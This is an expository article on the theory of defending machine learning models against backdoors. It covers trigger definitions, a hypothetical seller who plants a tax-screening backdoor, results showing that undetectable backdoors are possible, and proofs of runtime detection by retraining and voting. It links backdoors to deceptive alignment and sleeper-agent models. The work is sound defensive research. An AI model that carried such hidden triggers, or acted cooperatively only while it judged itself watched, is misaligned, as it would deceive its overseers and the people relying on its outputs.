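# Defending against backdoors when the defender knows or controls how a model was trained

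## Backdoors, triggers and what a defender can see

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden change that makes the model misbehave on certain rare inputs, called triggers, while it behaves normally on nearly everything else. An attacker can plant one by corrupting some of the training data, tampering with the training run, or editing the finished model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Security researchers have been developing attacks and defenses in response to each other since at least 2017, mostly by trial and error. Since 2022, theoretical computer scientists have been proving which defenses can and cannot work, and much in their proofs depends on what the defender knows about how the model was produced. That knowledge also matters to researchers who worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves cooperatively because it judges that it is in training,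 since such a model would look much like a backdoored one.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical case. The US tax authority lacks the expertise to build a model for the first screening of tax filings, so it buys one from a company named Eve. A human auditor examines the filings that the model flags, and the rest go through unexamined. The authority can confirm for itself that the model gives the right verdict on 90% of randomly chosen filings. But Eve has also built in a hidden behavior. The model might always pass filings from people on a secret list and tend to send people on a second list to audit. Or it might let Eve offer a service to tax evaders, in which a tiny alteration to any fraudulent filing, perhaps writing "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street", flips the verdict to honest, and only Eve holds the key for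 working out which alteration to make.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, put the idea into a formula. Write D for the distribution of ordinary inputs, f for the original function, which answers 0 or 1, and f* for the backdoored function. Then f* is a valid backdoored version of f with trigger x* if

Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn at random from D, but f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

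ε caps how often the two functions may disagree on ordinary inputs. Under this definition, a trigger is an input on which the backdoored function differs from the original, whether or not the original is correct. Eve's model would get one filing in ten wrong even without a backdoor, so a wrong verdict does not indicate a trigger.

### Why testing misses rare triggers

Suppose the trigger is a forty-bit password hidden in the low-order digits of a filing. A random filing contains it with probability 2^-40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. The chance that N independent random tests include at least one trigger is 1 − (1 − 2^-40)^N, which is nearly N/2^40 when N is much smaller than 2^40. A billion tests therefore have about a 0.09% chance of including a trigger. The tester needs about 760 billion tests for a 50% chance, which would take 24 years at a thousand tests per second. Adding ten bits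 to the password multiplies that time by about a thousand and takes the attacker almost no extra effort.

Even a test that happened to set off the backdoor might not reveal it. A model with 90% accuracy makes about a hundred million errors in a billion tests, and the tester would have to pick out the backdoor's error from among these.

Triggers are rare, but the attacker can construct one on demand. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources its loan classifier. The bank can measure the classifier's overall accuracy on held-out data, but random spot checks give it almost no information about rare inputs. The seller can run a "profile-cleaning" business on the side, telling customers which digits of the requested amount to change.

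### Four tasks

"Detecting backdoors" can mean any of several tasks, and a proof about one often leaves the others unresolved.

In static detection, the tax authority has the model but no particular input, and must decide before signing the contract whether the model contains a backdoor. In runtime detection, it has the model and a filing that has just arrived, and must decide whether that filing is a trigger. (The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, calls this "dynamic" detection.) Removal means getting clean answers from the suspect model whether or not it has a backdoor. Reconstruction means recovering the trigger rule, the function that determines which inputs are triggers. In the tax case, that would be a general account of which alterations Eve's model responds to.

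A defender who succeeds at runtime detection may still fail at static detection. Even one who could judge any single filing perfectly would have to come across a trigger before knowing that the model has one, and the arithmetic above makes that unlikely. A correct static verdict justifies sending the model back to Eve, but an auditor cannot use it to work out which of last year's filings to reopen. Runtime detection suits a defender who means to keep using the model. Christiano and colleagues observe that it is enough when the attacker can modify the model only once, because flagging triggers as they arrive is like letting the defender make a last modification after the attacker's.

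For a model that answers only yes or no, detecting triggers at runtime is equivalent to recovering the original answer. If the input is a trigger, the original answer is the opposite of the one the model gives, and a defender who knew the original answer could compare the two. Removal, as Goldwasser and colleagues defined it in 2024, is a looser requirement. The clean answers must be accurate on average and essentially the same whatever the attacker did to the model, but they need not match those of any particular original. They compare removal to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody has seen and does no harm if there were none. The defender can remove backdoors "globally", by producing a whole clean model, or "locally", by producing a clean answer for one input at a time. Either way, the procedure must take less computation than training a new model from scratch, or the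 defender would have no reason to buy Eve's.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) makes the case for reconstructing the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. If the trigger is one fixed word, a filter can block it. If the trigger is a writing style or a statistical pattern, the attacker can produce a new trigger for each one the defender blocks, so only the rule itself is useful. Kaneko distinguishes reconstruction from detecting that a backdoor exists, finding a single trigger, and removing the behavior. Reconstruction is closely related to runtime detection, because a runtime detector that never erred would compute the trigger rule. The main difference is that Kaneko's defender starts with a sample of inputs labeled as triggers or non-triggers, perhaps from an investigation after an incident, while a runtime defender has never knowingly seen a trigger.

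Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* also tests runtime detection on real language models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on cue. Simple linear tests on the models' internal activations revealed whether a prompt would trigger the bad behavior. Anthropic leaves open whether such tests would work on a model that developed its bad behavior naturally.

### Grades of access

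A statement that defense is possible, or impossible, means little without a statement of what the defender holds. Six grades come up in this literature:

1. Querying the model, which means choosing inputs and reading the outputs. This is black-box access.
2. Reading the model's code, including its architecture and every weight. This is white-box access, and it includes the power to query, since the defender can run the model at will.
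3. Knowing the input distribution, at least well enough to draw random inputs from it.
4. Running the training, on data that may still come from someone else.
5. Choosing the random numbers that training consumes, for instance those that set the initial weights.
6. Keeping a training record: the data, the code, the random choices and the intermediate states of the model.

The order is only roughly one of increasing strength. Knowledge of the input distribution is different in kind from knowledge of the code, and a defender can have it without inspecting the model. The 2024 removal procedures of Goldwasser and colleagues need queries and a known input distribution, and some also take random inputs with true labels. They show that removal in their sense is impossible without some assumption about the distribution. In the setting of Christiano and colleagues, the defender reads the full description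 of the model but gets labels only from that suspect model, so the labels are only as trustworthy as the model.

The meaning of "white-box" also varies between papers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) includes the training data in the white-box view. Kaneko includes the system prompt and the deployed model's configuration, and assumes that the training procedure is public. Christiano and colleagues include only the description of the function.

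"Training access" is a loose phrase that can mean running the training, choosing its random numbers, or keeping a record of it, and each protects against different attacks. Kaneko lists four channels through which a trigger rule can get into a model: the labels of the training data, inputs the attacker has crafted around the rule, the randomness of training, and direct edits to the weights. A defender who runs the training prevents direct edits, but closing the randomness channel takes further measures. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the provider prove it drew them properly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The attacker can still use the labels and inputs if the data come from outside.

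A training record gives the defender a chance to see afterwards what came through each channel, but it does not close any of them. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the work with Christiano, Hilton (2024) proposes monitoring the data and the model during training to catch the moment a backdoor is inserted. An auditor can also use a record of a run that somebody else carried out, but the audit's reliability then depends on how honestly the run was recorded.

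A defender can specify how a model is trained without controlling the training. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes a client who prescribes the architecture and training procedure, lets another company do the computing, and inspects every weight on delivery. That client has white-box access to the finished model but no control over the training run.

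### Learning, and the limits of fast computation

The proofs about these defenders use learning theory to determine how many examples it takes to recover a function, and cryptography to determine what no fast algorithm can recover.

A class of functions is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct", a notion Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984) if some algorithm, given enough random inputs with correct labels, has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule that errs on at most a fraction α of inputs. The algorithm must work for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs, however small α and δ are.

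For example, a tax rule might flag every filing with deductions above a cutoff the learner doesn't know. The learner sets its own cutoff at the smallest flagged amount among its examples, so it errs only on filings between the true cutoff and its own. For those filings to make up more than 1% of the total, every example must have missed the 1% of filings just above the true cutoff. The probability that m examples all miss it is 0.99^m, which drops below 1% at m = 459, so 459 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. In general, about (1/α) ln(1/δ) examples are enough to keep the error rate to at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

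Now suppose the labels come from Eve's model, which contains a trigger of frequency 2^-40. Such a trigger is so rare that testing is unlikely to find it, and for the same reason it is unlikely to be in the sample. The chance that any of the 459 examples is a trigger is about 4 in 10 billion, and the learner almost certainly ends up with a cutoff close to the clean one.

Richer classes need more examples, and the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures how rich a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A rule that flags every amount above a cutoff can flag or pass any single amount, but given two amounts it can never flag the smaller and pass the larger, so cutoffs have dimension 1. Rules that flag everything inside an interval can label two amounts in all four ways, but given three they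 cannot flag the outer two and pass the middle one, so intervals have dimension 2. For a class of dimension d, on the order of (d log(1/α) + log(1/δ))/α examples suffice. For neural networks d grows with the number of weights, and Kaneko concedes that the bound is loose at the size of current language models. It is useful for estimating how the need for data scales, but it poorly predicts how much data a particular model will take.

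None of this accounts for computing time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n. With n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a millisecond on a machine that does a billion steps a second, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 40 trillion years. Theorists call a task efficient if a polynomial-time algorithm can do it, and "efficiently PAC learnable" adds that requirement to the definition above. Efficiency in this sense describes how the number of steps grows with n, so it doesn't directly apply to a model of one fixed size.

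Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which of them a sample came from with more than a negligible edge over guessing. Negligible means smaller than one over any polynomial in n, once n is large enough. Suppose one machine prints 1,000 truly random bits, and another uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a random 100-bit seed into 1,000 bits. The second machine can print at most 2^100 of the 2^1000 possible strings, so someone with unlimited time could tell the machines apart by trying every seed, but nobody with a realistic computer could if the generator is sound.

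When the objects are models instead of bit strings, this becomes a guessing game. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), a challenger gives the defender the full weights of either a clean model or a backdoored one, and the defender has to say which it is. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) study a class of deep networks in which the distributions of clean and backdoored models are nearly identical, so even a test with unlimited time can do only slightly better than guessing.

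Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can backdoor certain simple networks in a way that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect, even given the complete model and its training data. Static detection can therefore be infeasible for any realistic defender. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues gave their defender an input to judge, and the 2024 work on removal aimed to remove a backdoor without first determining whether the model had one.

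## Spotting a trigger by retraining and voting

Christiano and colleagues model runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both players know the class F of functions that the model might compute, for instance all networks of a certain architecture. Each function in F takes n bits of input and answers 0 or 1. The attacker also knows the defender's method in advance. If we picture a neutral referee who makes the random draws, one round goes like this:

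1. The attacker chooses the input distribution D and an original function f from F.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D and shows it to the attacker.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, also from F.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input x from D. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*.
5. The defender, who has not seen the coin, answers "accept" or "reject".

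The backdoored function f* is valid if it differs from f at x* and disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D. The defender wins on heads by accepting and on tails by rejecting. If f* breaks either condition, the defender wins on tails regardless of its answer, so an attacker who can't find a valid backdoor for a particular trigger loses on tails. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including those with unlimited computing time. Random guessing wins half the rounds, so a confidence of 1/2 is always achievable.

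The defender receives the full description of a function f', an input x', the answer f'(x'), the values of ε and δ, and as many random examples as the method calls for. Each example is an input x drawn from D and labeled with f'(x), the suspect model's own answer. On tails, then, the attacker's function labels all the data that the defender uses to check it. The tax authority would be in this position if it had old filings in its archive but no verdicts on them, and let Eve's model supply the verdicts. It could rely only on the fact that Eve's backdoor changes at most a fraction ε of those verdicts.

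The attacker in this game has more freedom than most real attackers. Kaneko points out that the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, which someone who can only corrupt training data cannot do. A defense that succeeds in the game therefore does not depend on how the backdoor got into the model.

However, the requirement that f* belong to F can be a serious obstacle for the attacker. If F contains only cutoff rules, the attacker must move the cutoff past x* to change the verdict on x*, which also changes the verdict on everything in between. That is valid only if x* lies very close to the original cutoff. Interval rules give the attacker more room, because the original rule can flag nothing and the backdoored one can flag an interval around x* that contains less than a fraction ε of filings.

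### Why the trigger comes after one function and before the other

Apart from validity, the game's only restriction on the attacker is that the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, use an input where the functions differ as the trigger, and call either function the original. The defender would have no basis for telling which function was the original.

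It also matters whether the attacker chooses the functions before or after seeing x*, as Christiano and colleagues show with a very simple class. Let F consist of the indicator functions, each of which equals 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, and let D be uniform over the 2^n inputs. If the attacker can choose both functions after seeing x*, they can take f to be the indicator of x* and f* to be the indicator of another random input. The two functions disagree on two of the 2^n inputs, so the backdoor is valid for any ε of at least 2/2^n. On heads the defender sees the indicator of a random point along with an unrelated random input. On tails the defender sees the same thing, since f* marks a random point unrelated to x*. (A small adjustment covers the case in which the two points coincide.) No method can do better than guessing, even though the class has VC dimension 1.

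In effect, the attacker has removed an existing backdoor instead of adding one. This trick stops working when f must be chosen before x*. If the attacker chooses the indicator of a point a as f, the trigger x* is almost certainly a different point, where f is 0. Then f* must be 1 at x*, and the only such function in the class is the indicator of x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever f'(x') = 1. This fails only when the random input is a, which has probability 2^-n.

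Drawing the trigger x* after both functions would make the game trivial for the defender. The two functions differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so they would almost always agree on a random trigger, and the attacker would forfeit. Drawing x* after the original function but before the backdoored one lets the attacker tailor only the backdoored function to it.

### The best possible confidence

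Let d be the VC dimension of F. The main theorem of Christiano and colleagues on defenders with unlimited computing time is that the best confidence anyone can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means some quantity between two fixed multiples of dε once d is large. Their proof gives the multiples. An attacker can always hold the defender to max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2), and a defender can always achieve at least max(1/2, 1 − 15dε). So the confidence can approach 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d. The same number d that governs how many examples a learner needs also governs how rare a disagreement must be before someone can catch it.

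The attacker's half of the proof uses a set S of d inputs that F "shatters", meaning that F can label them in every possible way. Such a set exists by the definition of VC dimension. The attacker picks one input s in S, gives each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε (or 1/(d − 1) if that is smaller), and gives s the remaining probability. A uniform distribution over S would not work in general, because changing the answer on a single input would change a fraction 1/d of all answers, which may exceed the limit ε.

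Next the attacker labels s with 0 and labels each other input in S by a fair coin toss. Since F shatters S, some f in F has exactly these labels. If the trigger is one of the d − 1 light inputs, the attacker flips f's label there and keeps its other labels on S, which gives a valid f* that is also in F. With either function, the defender sees a row of fair coin tosses and a randomly chosen position in it, because flipping one toss leaves the row just as random. So when the trigger is a light input, the defender can only guess whether the function is f or f*.

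When x' = s, the attacker has no valid backdoor, so the defender always wins by accepting. The light inputs have total probability p = min(1, (d − 1)ε), so the defender wins with probability (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. The proof picks f at random, but for any given method, at least one f is as good for the attacker as the average or better, and the attacker can choose that one. The argument doesn't depend on the defender's speed, so more computing power would not help.

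### Predicting one label from the others

In the other half of the proof, the defender predicts the original function's answer at x' and compares it with f'(x'). To make the prediction, the defender uses a prediction strategy, a procedure that predicts a new input's label from labeled random inputs. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published one in 1994. Given m − 1 correctly labeled examples, it mislabels the m-th input with probability at most d/m, for every function in the class and every distribution.

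The strategy uses a graph in which each point is a labeling of the m inputs, including the new one, that some function in F produces. A line joins two labelings if they differ on exactly one input. The strategy puts an arrow on every line beforehand, without using the labels. At most two labelings match the m − 1 known labels. If there is one, the strategy predicts the label it gives the new input. If there are two, they differ only on the new input, so a line joins them, and the strategy predicts the new input's label in the labeling at the arrow's head.

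Cutoff rules make this concrete. For deductions of $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, these rules can produce four labelings, 000, 001, 011 and 111, where 1 means "flag". The lines join them in a chain. Let every arrow point toward fewer flags:

111 → 011 → 001 → 000.

Suppose the truth is 001. If the new filing is the one for $10,000, the known labels fit only 001, and the prediction is right. If it is the one for $20,000, the candidates are 001 and 011, the arrow points to 001, and the prediction is right again. If it is the one for $30,000, the candidates are 001 and 000, the arrow points to 000, and the prediction is wrong. The strategy makes one error in three cases, which equals d/m. (With the arrows pointing this way, it makes the same predictions as the cutoff learner in the previous section.)

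*When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) sketches the general proof, which is hardly longer. The strategy errs on an input only if the arrow for that input points away from the true labeling. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that in a class of VC dimension d, one can always choose the arrows so that at most d of them point away from any given labeling. The strategy therefore errs on at most d of the m inputs. Since the inputs are random draws, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the strategy errs on the new input with probability at most d/m.

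*The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* (Li, Long and Srinivasan) proved that the bound is within a factor of 1 + o(1) of the best that any algorithm can guarantee, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero. This guarantee covers average error, which is all the defense below needs. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) disproved Warmuth's conjecture that the method is also optimal for achieving low error with high probability.

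### Small samples and many votes

The defender cannot just run this predictor on a huge sample, because on tails the labels come from f*. More examples make the predictor more accurate but also raise the chance of including an input on which f* differs from f, and one such input could be enough to teach the predictor the backdoor. Each input has at most an ε chance of being one, so the probability that a sample of m − 1 inputs contains at least one is at most (m − 1)ε.

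Christiano and colleagues resolve this by keeping each sample small and repeating the procedure. They adapt a scheme that *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) used for learning from partly corrupted data. The defender takes m just above 1/(5ε), so each sample has at most a 1 in 5 chance of containing a disagreement. The defender then draws r independent samples and makes one prediction for x' from each. If more than half of the predictions differ from f'(x'), the defender rejects, and otherwise accepts.

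When the coin lands heads, every label is correct, and on average at most a fraction d/m of the predictions are wrong. By Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k), the chance that more than half are wrong is at most 2d/m, which bounds the chance of a false alarm.

On tails, a prediction can go wrong in two ways. Its sample may contain an input on which f and f* disagree, or the predictor may get x* wrong even though all its labels match f. If at least half the predictions are wrong, one of these causes must affect at least a quarter of all the predictions. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the second cause affects that many is at most 4d/m. For the first cause, the samples are independent and each contains a disagreement with probability at most 1/5. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent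 trials strays from its expected value, then gives a probability of at most exp(−2(1/4 − 1/5)²r) = exp(−r/200), which the defender can make as small as desired by using more votes.

Voting does not reduce the other kind of error in the same way. If x* is a filing just above the true cutoff, predictors trained on different samples will tend to get it wrong together. The defender is protected only because such inputs are rare under D. Here the proof relies on the trigger being drawn at random after f is chosen, because an attacker who could choose x* would look for such an input.

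Averaging over the two sides of the coin, the defender wins with probability at least

1 − 3d/m − ½ exp(−r/200),

and since 1/m is less than 5ε, this exceeds 1 − 15dε when r is large enough.

In the interval example, almost every sample drawn from the backdoored rule contains only unflagged filings. A reasonable learner therefore returns a rule that flags nothing, which disagrees with the model on x*. Christiano and colleagues explain the general case similarly. When ε is small compared with 1/d, the attacker has to choose a "strange" function, and retraining on a modest sample produces a similar but more "normal" one. This method combines distillation (training a new model on an old one's outputs) with ensembling (letting several models vote), and it acts as a form of regularization, which favors simpler functions over contrived ones.

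### What the bound is worth in numbers

For a class of VC dimension 100 and a backdoor with ε = 10^-5, a defender who uses samples of 20,000 inputs has d/m of about 0.5%. False alarms occur at most about 1% of the time and misses about 2%. With 1,400 votes, the remaining term, exp(−7), is about 0.001, and the overall success rate is at least about 98.5%. The attack on the shattered set shows that no defender can guarantee a success rate above 99.95%.

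The 1,400 samples contain 28 million inputs in total, and the two functions disagree on perhaps 280 of them. A single retraining on all the inputs would almost certainly include some of these disagreements. A single retraining on a smaller sample would avoid most of the risk, but the best failure bound this reasoning gives is about √(2dε), or 4.5%, with a sample of about 4,500 inputs. Voting lowers the bound to 1.5%. Its advantage grows as disagreements become rarer, because its bound shrinks in proportion to ε, while the bound for a single retraining shrinks only in proportion to √ε.

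With d = 100 and ε = 10^-3, the voting guarantee is vacuous because 1 − 15dε equals −0.5, which is worse than random guessing. Defense may still be possible, since the attack on the shattered set only limits the defender's success rate to about 95%. The constants in the proof leave the best achievable rate anywhere between 50% and 95%. At this dimension, the guarantee beats guessing only when ε is below about 1 in 3,000, and the attacker can reduce the defender to random guessing once ε reaches 1 in 99.

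The result also looks better than it would in daily use, because a defender in the game faces a trigger half the time. Suppose only one in 100,000 filings reaching the tax authority is a trigger. A false alarm rate of 1% would then mean about a thousand false alarms for every real trigger. That may be tolerable if an alarm only sends the filing to a human auditor, but an alarm would be poor evidence for accusing Eve of fraud.

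The theorem also does not cover one of Eve's schemes, in which her customers write a forty-bit password into their filings. These filings look nothing like random draws from D, and a predictor with a low error rate on ordinary filings may behave in any way on them. The game does describe well the scheme in which a random taxpayer pays for a place on Eve's secret list and she alters the model to pass that filing.

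The numbers are much less favorable for neural networks. The Alignment Research Center notes that a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If a network with a billion parameters has a VC dimension of one billion, the voting guarantee applies only when ε is below about 3 in 100 billion, and each of the many retrainings needs at least six billion examples. The Center adds that the defense works by learning, so if networks learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires, the defense would benefit too. That is a reason to hope the defense could work at this scale, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

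### Averaging over nearby functions

Christiano and colleagues also analyze a strategy that needs no retraining. The defender knows that f' is close to f overall but doesn't trust it on every input, so the defender checks the outputs of functions near f' at x', which Christiano and colleagues compare to squinting.

To make it precise, let |h − g| be the fraction of inputs from D on which h and g differ. The defender starts with a prior P, a set of weights on the functions in F fixed beforehand, and reweights it around f':

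Q_f'(h) is proportional to P(h) · exp(−m|h − f'|).

The weight of a function h falls exponentially with its distance from f' (a Boltzmann distribution). The number m sets how sharply the weight falls. It acts roughly like a sample size, because h and f' agree on m random inputs with probability (1 − |h − f'|)^m, or about exp(−m|h − f'|). The defender draws one function h from Q_f' and accepts if h(x') = f'(x') and rejects otherwise. This gives the right answer whenever h(x') = f(x').

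If m is small, the neighborhood is wide and its functions are poor guides to f. If m is large, the neighborhood is narrow and the attacker's change to the center affects it too much. The proof controls the second effect with the triangle inequality. Moving the center from f to f' changes the distance to any h by at most |f − f'|. This alters the exponential factor by at most exp(m|f − f'|), and the total by which one divides to make the weights add up to 1 by at most the same factor. So

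Q_f'(h) ≤ exp(2m|f − f'|) · Q_f(h) for every h.

Suppose ε = 10^-5 and m = 50,000. Then the backdoor can multiply the weight of any function by at most e, about 2.7. If functions that are wrong at x* have 1% of the weight around f, they have at most 2.7% around f*. This holds however the attacker fits f* to the trigger. Because x* is drawn at random after f is chosen, the average weight around f of functions that are wrong at x* equals the average distance from f of a function drawn from Q_f. The defender's failure rate is at most exp(2mε) times that distance.

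What remains is to show that the distance is small. A class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most about (em/d)^d ways, a fact known as the Sauer–Shelah lemma. With d = 100 and m = 50,000 that allows about 10^313 labelings, out of the 10^15,051 that a class without restrictions could produce. A prior that spreads its weight suitably over the possible labelings gives enough of it to functions that resemble f, whichever f the attacker picked. One way to build such a prior is to draw m random inputs, pick one of the labelings that F allows for them, each with equal probability, and take any function that fits it. The average distance then comes out at the order of (d/m) log(m/d), and setting m = 1/ε gives a failure rate of order

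dε · log(1/(dε)).

The logarithm makes this bound on the failure rate weaker than the bound for the vote. For d = 100 and ε = 10^-5 the logarithm is about 7, though the constants matter as well. With m = 50,000, the prior that makes the labelings as unpredictable as possible, and the explicit form of the lemma, the bound is about 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the vote.

The logarithm arises because the weights fall off gradually. A function that differs from f on a fraction 1/m of inputs loses only about 63% of its weight, and a rich class may contain many such functions. Christiano and colleagues compare this to learning from m examples with a constant fraction mislabeled, so that some doubt always remains. They also construct classes for which the average distance is of order (d/m) log(m/d) under every prior, so a sharper analysis of the same inequality would not remove the logarithm.

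They nevertheless consider this strategy more promising than the vote for catching real backdoors. It needs only one draw, while the vote needs many retrainings. An approximate version could also avoid training from scratch by randomly perturbing the suspect model's weights, a technique other researchers have used to prove that networks generalize. A defender can check how well the method suits a particular model by measuring how far functions drawn around f' typically lie from f'. If mε is small, the corresponding distance for the unseen f cannot be much larger. However, the theorem covers exact draws from the weighted class. It does not prove that a practical approximation works, because randomly perturbed networks may be quite different from those draws.

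### When fast learning gives fast defense

The vote as described is far too slow to run, because the predictor of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time to search over ways of placing arrows on an enormous graph. Christiano and colleagues therefore define a version of defendability that requires the defender to be fast. A class is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ and every ε below 1/p(n, 1/δ), a method that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with probability at least 1 − δ.

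The definition needs the condition on ε, which limits the attacker. If the definition demanded high confidence for every ε, only trivial classes would meet it, because the attack on the shattered set works however fast the defender is.

With the condition in place, every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The proof keeps the vote and replaces the slow predictor with the fast learner:

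1. The defender runs the learner with both its error rate and its probability of failure set to δ/12, then evaluates the learned rule at x'. Each prediction is wrong with probability at most δ/6, provided the labels come from f.
2. The learner needs some number q of examples, which is at most polynomial in n and 1/δ. If ε is at most 1/(5q), a sample of that size contains a disagreement with probability at most 1/5, as before.
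3. The defender takes slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes, so that exp(−r/200) is below δ.

On heads, the failure rate is at most twice δ/6, or δ/3. On tails, it is at most four times δ/6 plus the voting term, which together are less than 2δ/3 + δ. Their average is less than δ. Since q is polynomial, the bound on ε from step 2 is also polynomial, and the total work is a modest number of runs of a fast algorithm.

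The polynomial limit on ε comes from the number of examples the learner needs. A learner that needs a million examples can tolerate a backdoor that changes one answer in five million or fewer, but not one that changes one in a thousand. At that rate, each sample would contain about a thousand changed answers.

The defender can easily do all of this for cutoff rules. To win 99% of rounds, the defender sets the learner's error rate and failure probability to 1 in 1,200 each and needs about 8,500 examples per vote. With 922 votes, the suspect model labels about 7.8 million filings in total, and finding the smallest flagged amount in each batch takes almost no time. The guarantee holds for any valid backdoor within the class that changes at most one verdict in about 42,500.

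PAC learning requires the learner to succeed on every distribution, and the defender must do the same because the attacker chooses D. But PAC learning also requires more than a defender needs. The learner must produce a rule that is right almost everywhere, while the defender only has to judge one input and already has a nearly correct model. The voting method uses only that model's outputs on random inputs, not its description. Christiano and colleagues show that the converse of their result fails, since a class can be efficiently defendable even though no fast algorithm can learn it.

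## Spotting a trigger without learning the function

The voting defense does not use the suspect model's description. Christiano and colleagues also found defenses that do. One is much faster than learning the function, and another works where fast learning is impossible.

### Functions too different to hide a backdoor

Christiano and colleagues analyze a class of 2^n functions defined by a table of random bits, with a row for each n-bit key and a column for each n-bit input. Each key defines a function that outputs the bit in the key's row and the input's column. The analysis uses the random oracle model, an idealized model of computation in which every program can look up any entry of such a table in one step.

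Let n be 20 and let all inputs be equally likely. Each row is then a run of 1,048,576 fair coin tosses, and two rows typically disagree on about half the inputs. Even among the roughly 550 billion pairs of rows, the chance that any pair disagrees on less than 49% of inputs is below 1 in 10^78. An attacker who starts from one row needs a second row that differs from it at the trigger and matches it almost everywhere else, and almost certainly no such row exists. The defender can therefore accept every time, which is correct when the game's coin lands heads. When it lands tails, the attacker forfeits because it has no valid backdoor.

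The attacker also chooses the input distribution D, but wouldn't win often enough by putting nearly all the probability on a few inputs where two rows happen to agree. An input with probability above ε can't be a trigger, because changing the answer there would break the limit on disagreements. The attacker therefore has to spread a fair share of the probability over many rare inputs, and two random rows typically disagree on about half of that share. The published calculation treats D as fixed before the random bits are drawn. An attacker who reads the table first has more freedom, but would need many different rows that all nearly agree on the same rare inputs. A counting argument shows that this almost never happens once ε is well below δ/n², where δ is the failure rate the defender will tolerate.

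Learning the function is harder because the learner sees inputs with their answers but doesn't know the key. With unlimited time it could try every key, and for n = 20 about forty examples would almost certainly single out the right one. That search takes on the order of 2^n lookups, and Christiano and colleagues prove that even an algorithm with 1.5^n steps fails when n is large, because each lookup gives information about only one row. With n = 100, such an algorithm can look at no more than about 3 rows in every 10 trillion. If it misses the right row, the answers it has seen are random bits that reveal nothing about the other answers.

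So the class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. However, the defender wins only because the attacker never gets to make a move. Christiano and colleagues call the example unsatisfying for this reason, and they repair it with special-cased functions. The description of such a function consists of a row of the table, one special input, and the output for that input. On every other input, the function follows its row.

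When all inputs are equally likely, the attacker now always has a valid backdoor. They keep the row, make x* the special input, and set its answer to the opposite of the original function's answer. (The two functions may disagree on a second input, because the original can have its own special input, whose answer goes back to the one in the row.) The defender reads the special input from the description and rejects if x' matches it. Under a different D, the special input might be common, and this rule would raise false alarms. The defender could detect this with a modest number of random draws and then safely accept, since a valid trigger is never common. Learning remains as hard as before, because one changed answer doesn't help the learner with the rest of the row.

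### Replacing the random table

Real computers have no random oracle. One could fix a random table in advance and prove the same result, but with n = 100 the table would have 2^200 entries, so nobody could evaluate the functions. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, there is also an example whose functions are quick to compute.

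They propose replacing the table with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function that no fast algorithm can tell from a random one without the key. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains why no fast algorithm can learn these functions. A successful learner could predict the function's outputs on new inputs. Nobody can do that for a truly random function, so testing the predictions on a few examples would distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one. The argument holds even if the learner chooses its own inputs.

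The hard part is showing that the class is defendable. Pseudorandomness concerns keys drawn at random, but an attacker can search for two keys whose functions nearly coincide. Some pseudorandom functions have many such pairs. One example can be built from any pseudorandom function by appending a random n-bit string a to its key and flipping the function's answer on the input a. Someone without the key is very unlikely to try a, so the new function is still pseudorandom. But two keys that differ only in a give functions that disagree on just two inputs.

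In this example the defender could read a from the key and reject it, much as with the special-cased functions. A general proof can't assume the key is this easy to read. It needs a pseudorandom function that either has no close pairs or has only close pairs the defender can recognize. Christiano and colleagues thought adapting their proof "might not be too challenging", but left the statement as a conjecture.

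### Measuring depth in a decision tree

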